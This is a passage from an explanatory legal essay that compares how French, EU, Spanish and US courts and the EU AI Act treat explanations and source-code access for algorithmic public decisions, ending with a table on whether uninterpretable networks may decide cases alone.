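France's constitutional court dealt with self-learning systems more directly, although no individual had complained about one. In 2018 a group of senators challenged a new data protection law before it took effect. The law let officials base some decisions about individuals entirely on an algorithm. The senators argued that if an algorithm could change its own rules, officials would not know which rules they had applied and could not publish them in advance.

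The Conseil constitutionnel (2018) upheld the law in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC*, but only because officials have to meet several conditions before they can rely on an algorithm alone:

- They must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, explain its main features. If they cannot disclose how it works without revealing a legally protected secret, they may not rely on it alone.
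- People must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. They can then go to court, and the judge can demand details of the algorithm.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

Officials must also have enough control over the algorithm to explain to each person, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how it handled their case. They therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules "without the control and validation" of those responsible.

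This is narrower than a ban on machine learning. A network that learns from past data and then stays fixed does not revise its own rules, and even one that keeps learning is allowed if officials approve the changes. But approval would mean little if officials could not understand what they were approving. A fixed network could still fail the test if officials could not explain its results in detail.

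The decision protects the ability to trace and contest a result. It also limits the use of zero-knowledge proofs, because French officials could not rely on a rule alone while keeping its main features secret, even if a proof showed that the rule had produced the result.

### What an explanation has to contain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the EU's highest court what information Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

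The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The judgment requires an explanation in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

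The court suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company could tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had earned €200 more a month. A company can work this out for a neural network without reading the weights, by changing one input at a time and running the network again. The EU standard may therefore be easier to meet with a neural network than the Italian one.

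Such an explanation helps people correct wrong facts. If the company had recorded the applicant's income €300 too low, she would know that the error mattered. But it is less useful for showing that the rule is unlawful, because several changes might each have reversed the decision, and a company could mention income while leaving out that a different postcode would also have reversed it. In school assignment, the explanation also depends on who else applied, so "You would have got a place if you lived 100 metres closer" may be true this year and false next year.

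Companies often object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. The court held that they must then give the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who decides how much the person may see. National laws cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The judgment mainly protects the ability to contest a result, and so does the individual right to an explanation that Vredenburgh defends. But the GDPR protects only human beings and their personal data, so a company that lost a neural auction could not use the GDPR to demand an explanation.

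### The source code of a benefit program

Spain offers vulnerable households a discount on electricity. Electricity companies check who qualifies with government software called BOSCO, which returns a yes or no without reasons. Errors in its configuration reportedly led to problems for thousands of vulnerable people. In 2018 Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the source code.

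Spain's transparency council let Civio see the technical specification and test results, but not the code. Two courts also sided with the government, which argued that the code was its intellectual property. A government expert had warned that attackers could use the code to reach personal records or mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers.

In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, issued in September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code (Tribunal Supremo, 2025). Civio (2025) summarizes the court's reasons for rejecting both objections. The government had not explained how disclosure would harm its intellectual property, which the court said deserves less protection when the state owns a program and does not sell it. On security, the court reasoned that designers can usually foresee the risks and guard against them, and that outsiders who read the code may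 find flaws officials have missed. It added that if a general fear of attacks justified refusal, nobody could ever obtain the source code of a public program.

Civio believes the ruling applies to every program that public bodies use to make decisions affecting citizens. That reading goes further than the judgment, which requires courts to weigh the risks in each case and holds that transparency *may* require access to source code. The judges gave weight to BOSCO's role in deciding who receives a social benefit and to the fact that it gives no reasons. They also noted that a single error in a program can affect thousands of people.

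The ruling helps experts trace the code's results and detect where they depart from the law. Few people entitled to the discount could read the code themselves, but Civio can read it for them.

Source code would reveal much less about a neural network. At the hearing, Civio asked for at least the part of the code that makes the decision, if it could not have all of it, so that it could check whether the program used the conditions set by law. A network has no such part, and its code mostly multiplies inputs by weights. Civio would also need the weights, and even then it could only test the program by giving it inputs and checking the outputs.

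### Scores that teachers could not check

The US Constitution does not let government take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. Property can include a job or benefit that the person has a legal claim to. Due process normally entitles people to notice of the reasons and a fair chance to respond.

The school district in Houston, Texas, used a private company's software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The company kept its method secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce their scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court held that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check for mistakes. The court did not order the company to reveal its method, reasoning that if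 a public body's use of a secret algorithm violated due process, the remedy was to end the policy.

The Houston scores had the same problem as school places. The district had told teachers that it could not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for the entire district, which would be expensive and might change everybody else's score. The judge criticised the system's "house-of-cards fragility".

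The parties settled later that year, before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not independently verify.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), disabled adults in Idaho challenged the formula the state used to set their care budgets. The state at first treated the formula as a trade secret. After experts examined it, a federal court found it so unreliable that it set budgets arbitrarily, in violation of due process. Without access to the formula, each person could have complained about their own budget, but they would have struggled to show that the state was miscalculating budgets in general.

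Both cases protect the ability to detect and contest errors, but neither establishes a general right to understand every public rule. The Houston court rejected the teachers' separate argument that the scoring system was too irrational to be constitutional, because governments may use crude methods to pursue legitimate goals. A family that gets a place at one public school but prefers another may also have no property interest for due process to protect.

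### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act created another right to an explanation. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

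The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those that assign people to schools, screen job applicants, assess eligibility for essential public benefits or check people's credit. The annex does not list auctions or ordinary tax calculation. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, notes that the right also excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or water supply, and that people must request the explanation from the organisation that used the system, not the company that built it. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which covers only those made without meaningful human involvement.

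The Act applies only to AI systems, which infer from their inputs how to produce an output. A family might therefore have a right to an explanation if a neural network assigned school places, but not if the district ran deferred acceptance on ordinary software. It is less clear whether the family would have that right if AI had discovered the rule and ordinary software applied it.

The EU's recent changes make it uncertain when the right begins. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, July 2026) postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not amend Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

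An operator could therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation until December 2027. A claimant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted it delayed. The operator's reading seems to fit the text better, because a system cannot easily count as high-risk before the classification rules apply.

People may have to wait longer for explanations of decisions made by older systems. If an operator starts using a high-risk system before the postponed rules take effect, the Act applies only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A city that began using a neural network to assign school places in 2026 might owe families no explanation under Article 86 until that date, although the GDPR could still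 require one.

### Appealing against the outcome alone

It would be simpler to let people challenge their result without seeing the rule. A human official would set the computer's answer aside and decide the case again. If the official found that the person should have won, the operator would correct the result or pay compensation.

The lower court in the BOSCO case reasoned similarly when it refused to release the code. It saw the program as only a tool and the legal question as whether the final decision followed the law. It thought judges could review that decision without knowing how the program had reached it.

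One advantage of this approach is that a rejected applicant needs only proof of income or family size, not a computer scientist. Another is that it works as well for a neural network as for a simple formula. The Italian teachers got better posts this way, because the ministry reassigned them by rank and preference before anyone had explained the algorithm. The French requirement that an appeal may not rest on the algorithm alone gives people something similar, although it comes with a right to information.

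But the official needs an independent standard for what the result should have been. Spanish law defines who qualifies for the discount, and Italian law specified how the ministry should use teachers' preferences. If a neural auction is the only definition of who should win, an official who ignores the network has no other way to decide. The operator would have to publish standards that the results must meet, such as never rejecting a student in favour of somebody with lower priority.

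Individual appeals also leave most mistakes in place if few people appeal. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 5,000 people a benefit worth €200 a year, and one in ten appeals. If every appeal succeeds, the government pays €100,000 a year but keeps the €900,000 it owes the others. It then has little financial reason to look for the cause. People who do not know the rule are less likely to realise they have grounds to appeal.

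A law could reduce this problem by requiring the operator to look for similar cases whenever an appeal succeeds. But somebody would need access to the rule to find out what went wrong and who else it affected. Investigating discrimination would also require access, since one family's result can rarely prove it. Researchers can sometimes detect discrimination in published results, as they did in New Orleans, but they may not be able to tell which part of the rule caused it.

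Compensation works better for some losses than for others. An auction house can refund an overcharge in full, but money is a poor substitute for several years at a better school. Outcome appeals are therefore most useful as a quick remedy for individuals, used alongside an auditor who can examine the rule and order changes to it.

### Do these laws forbid rules designed by AI?

None of these laws forbids a rule just because AI designed it. If a search produced a short list of priorities that officials could explain and defend, they could adopt it like any other proposal. The laws differ more over whether a network that nobody can interpret may decide cases by itself.

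| Law | Could an uninterpretable network decide alone? |
|---|---|
| Italian ruling | Probably not, because officials must translate it into a legal rule |
| French decision | Probably not, because officials must explain each result in detail |
| EU ruling on the GDPR | Perhaps, where the law allows automated decisions and the operator can explain how it used the person's data |
| Spanish ruling | Perhaps, but the government may have to release the code |
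| US due process | Perhaps, if people have a real chance to find and correct errors |
| Article 86 | Perhaps, if the operator can explain the system's role and the decision's main elements |

These laws mostly concern decisions about individuals. A legislature that adopts a general rule, such as a tax schedule, faces different limits. In the same 2018 decision, the Conseil constitutionnel repeated that French legislators must write provisions that are precise enough and unambiguous. Seven tax rates chosen by the AI Economist could meet that standard even if nobody could explain why they were the best ones. A statute that calculated each person's tax from a million weights would be mathematically precise, but taxpayers could not learn from it what they owed. Of the rulings covered so far, the German judgment on voting computers comes closest to banning a type of system outright, and it applies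 only to elections.
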